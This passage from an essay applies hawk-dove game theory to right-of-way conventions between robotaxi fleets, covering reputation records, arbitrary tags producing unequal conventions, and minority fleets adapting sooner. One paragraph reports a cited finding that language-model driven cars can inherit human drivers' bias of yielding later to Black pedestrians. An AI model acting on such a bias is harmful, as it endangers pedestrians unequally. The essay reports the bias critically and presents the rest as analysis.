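4 / (4 + 3) = 57%.

Defenders then have no reason to fight much more often than that. Once nearly all of them fight at about this rate, their records look the same and challengers stop checking them. Defenders can then yield without losing anything, and challengers soon start taking again. In a simulation where challengers could see 35 past responses, deterrence collapsed.

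Even with the short record, a population can reach a state where challengers always take and defenders always yield. Few starting points lead to this outcome if getting information lowers an agent's payoff much less than fighting does. This suggests that a new fleet should establish a reputation for firmness early, before others learn that its cars give way.

A record of this kind could help sustain right of way, but it has to show each agent's role as well as its move. A car that pressed on yesterday may have been defending its own priority or taking another car's. Berger and De Silva avoid this problem by recording only what agents did as defenders. On the road, somebody would have to establish which car arrived first, which takes more than a list of clashes. Without that information, lasting identities would help fleets that refuse to yield even when another car has priority as much as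 they help fleets that defend the convention.

Keeping the record also imposes a burden. In the model, challengers bear it by checking and defenders by fighting. Robotaxi companies could keep a joint register more cheaply, but whoever ran it and settled disputes would have some of the power of a controller.

### Stable and unfair

Dividing agents into two groups can be enough to produce an unequal convention. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* describes an experiment in which people played a hawk-dove game continuously for two minutes at a time. When any player could meet any other, their behaviour came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two groups and met only the other group, they moved towards an equilibrium in which one group pressed on and the other yielded.

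Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young showed how a meaningless marker can have this effect in a bargaining model. Two agents divide 100 by each demanding 30, 50 or 70, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Each agent usually chooses the demand that would do best against the earlier demands it remembers. If agents carry a visible tag, such as a colour, they can come to expect agents of one colour to demand 70 and agents of the other to demand 30. An agent that expects its partner to demand 70 does best by demanding 30, which confirms the partner's expectation. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that categories such as gender can work the same way, producing inequality even without prejudice or differences in ability.

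Group size can influence which side loses. O'Connor describes how a minority can be at a disadvantage because its members meet the majority far more often than the reverse, so they adapt sooner. Suppose company A runs 90% of the cars in a city and company B runs 10%. If they meet at random, each B car meets A cars nine times as often as each A car meets B cars. If both fleets begin by pressing on, B's cars will probably learn to yield before A's do, and A's will then gain nothing by changing. If both begin by yielding, learning faster could help B, because its cars would learn to press on first.

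Agents can also pick up markers from people. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites earlier findings that Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer than White pedestrians for drivers to yield. Cars driven by language models can inherit such biases, as the paper's title indicates. A bias like this can be stable because the pedestrians who wait would risk their lives by stepping out.

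One defence of unequal conventions is that both sides may still be better off than if they fought. On the narrow street, this depends on what would replace the convention. If A's cars always go first, A gets 4 per meeting and B gets 0. B does better than it would by clashing every time (−3 per meeting), but worse than in the mixed equilibrium (0.5 per meeting on average). To do better than the mixed equilibrium, B would have to go first in more than one meeting out of eight. Alternatively, A could always go first and pay B slightly more than 0.5 per meeting, keeping almost 3.5.

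Even when both sides gain, the argument gives B a reason to obey the convention but no reason to prefer it. Owner-first would avoid just as many clashes and, if both sides were equally likely to arrive first, would give each an average of 2.

A company can resist an unfair convention more effectively than scattered individuals can, because it can change its whole fleet at once. Suppose B's cars start pressing on whenever they arrive first, and A's cars eventually learn to yield to them. Each clash before then gives B 3 less than yielding would have, but afterward B averages 2 per meeting instead of 0, so 150 later meetings would make up for 100 clashes. The plan fails if A refuses to adapt, and passengers involved in the clashes might not think the change was worth it.
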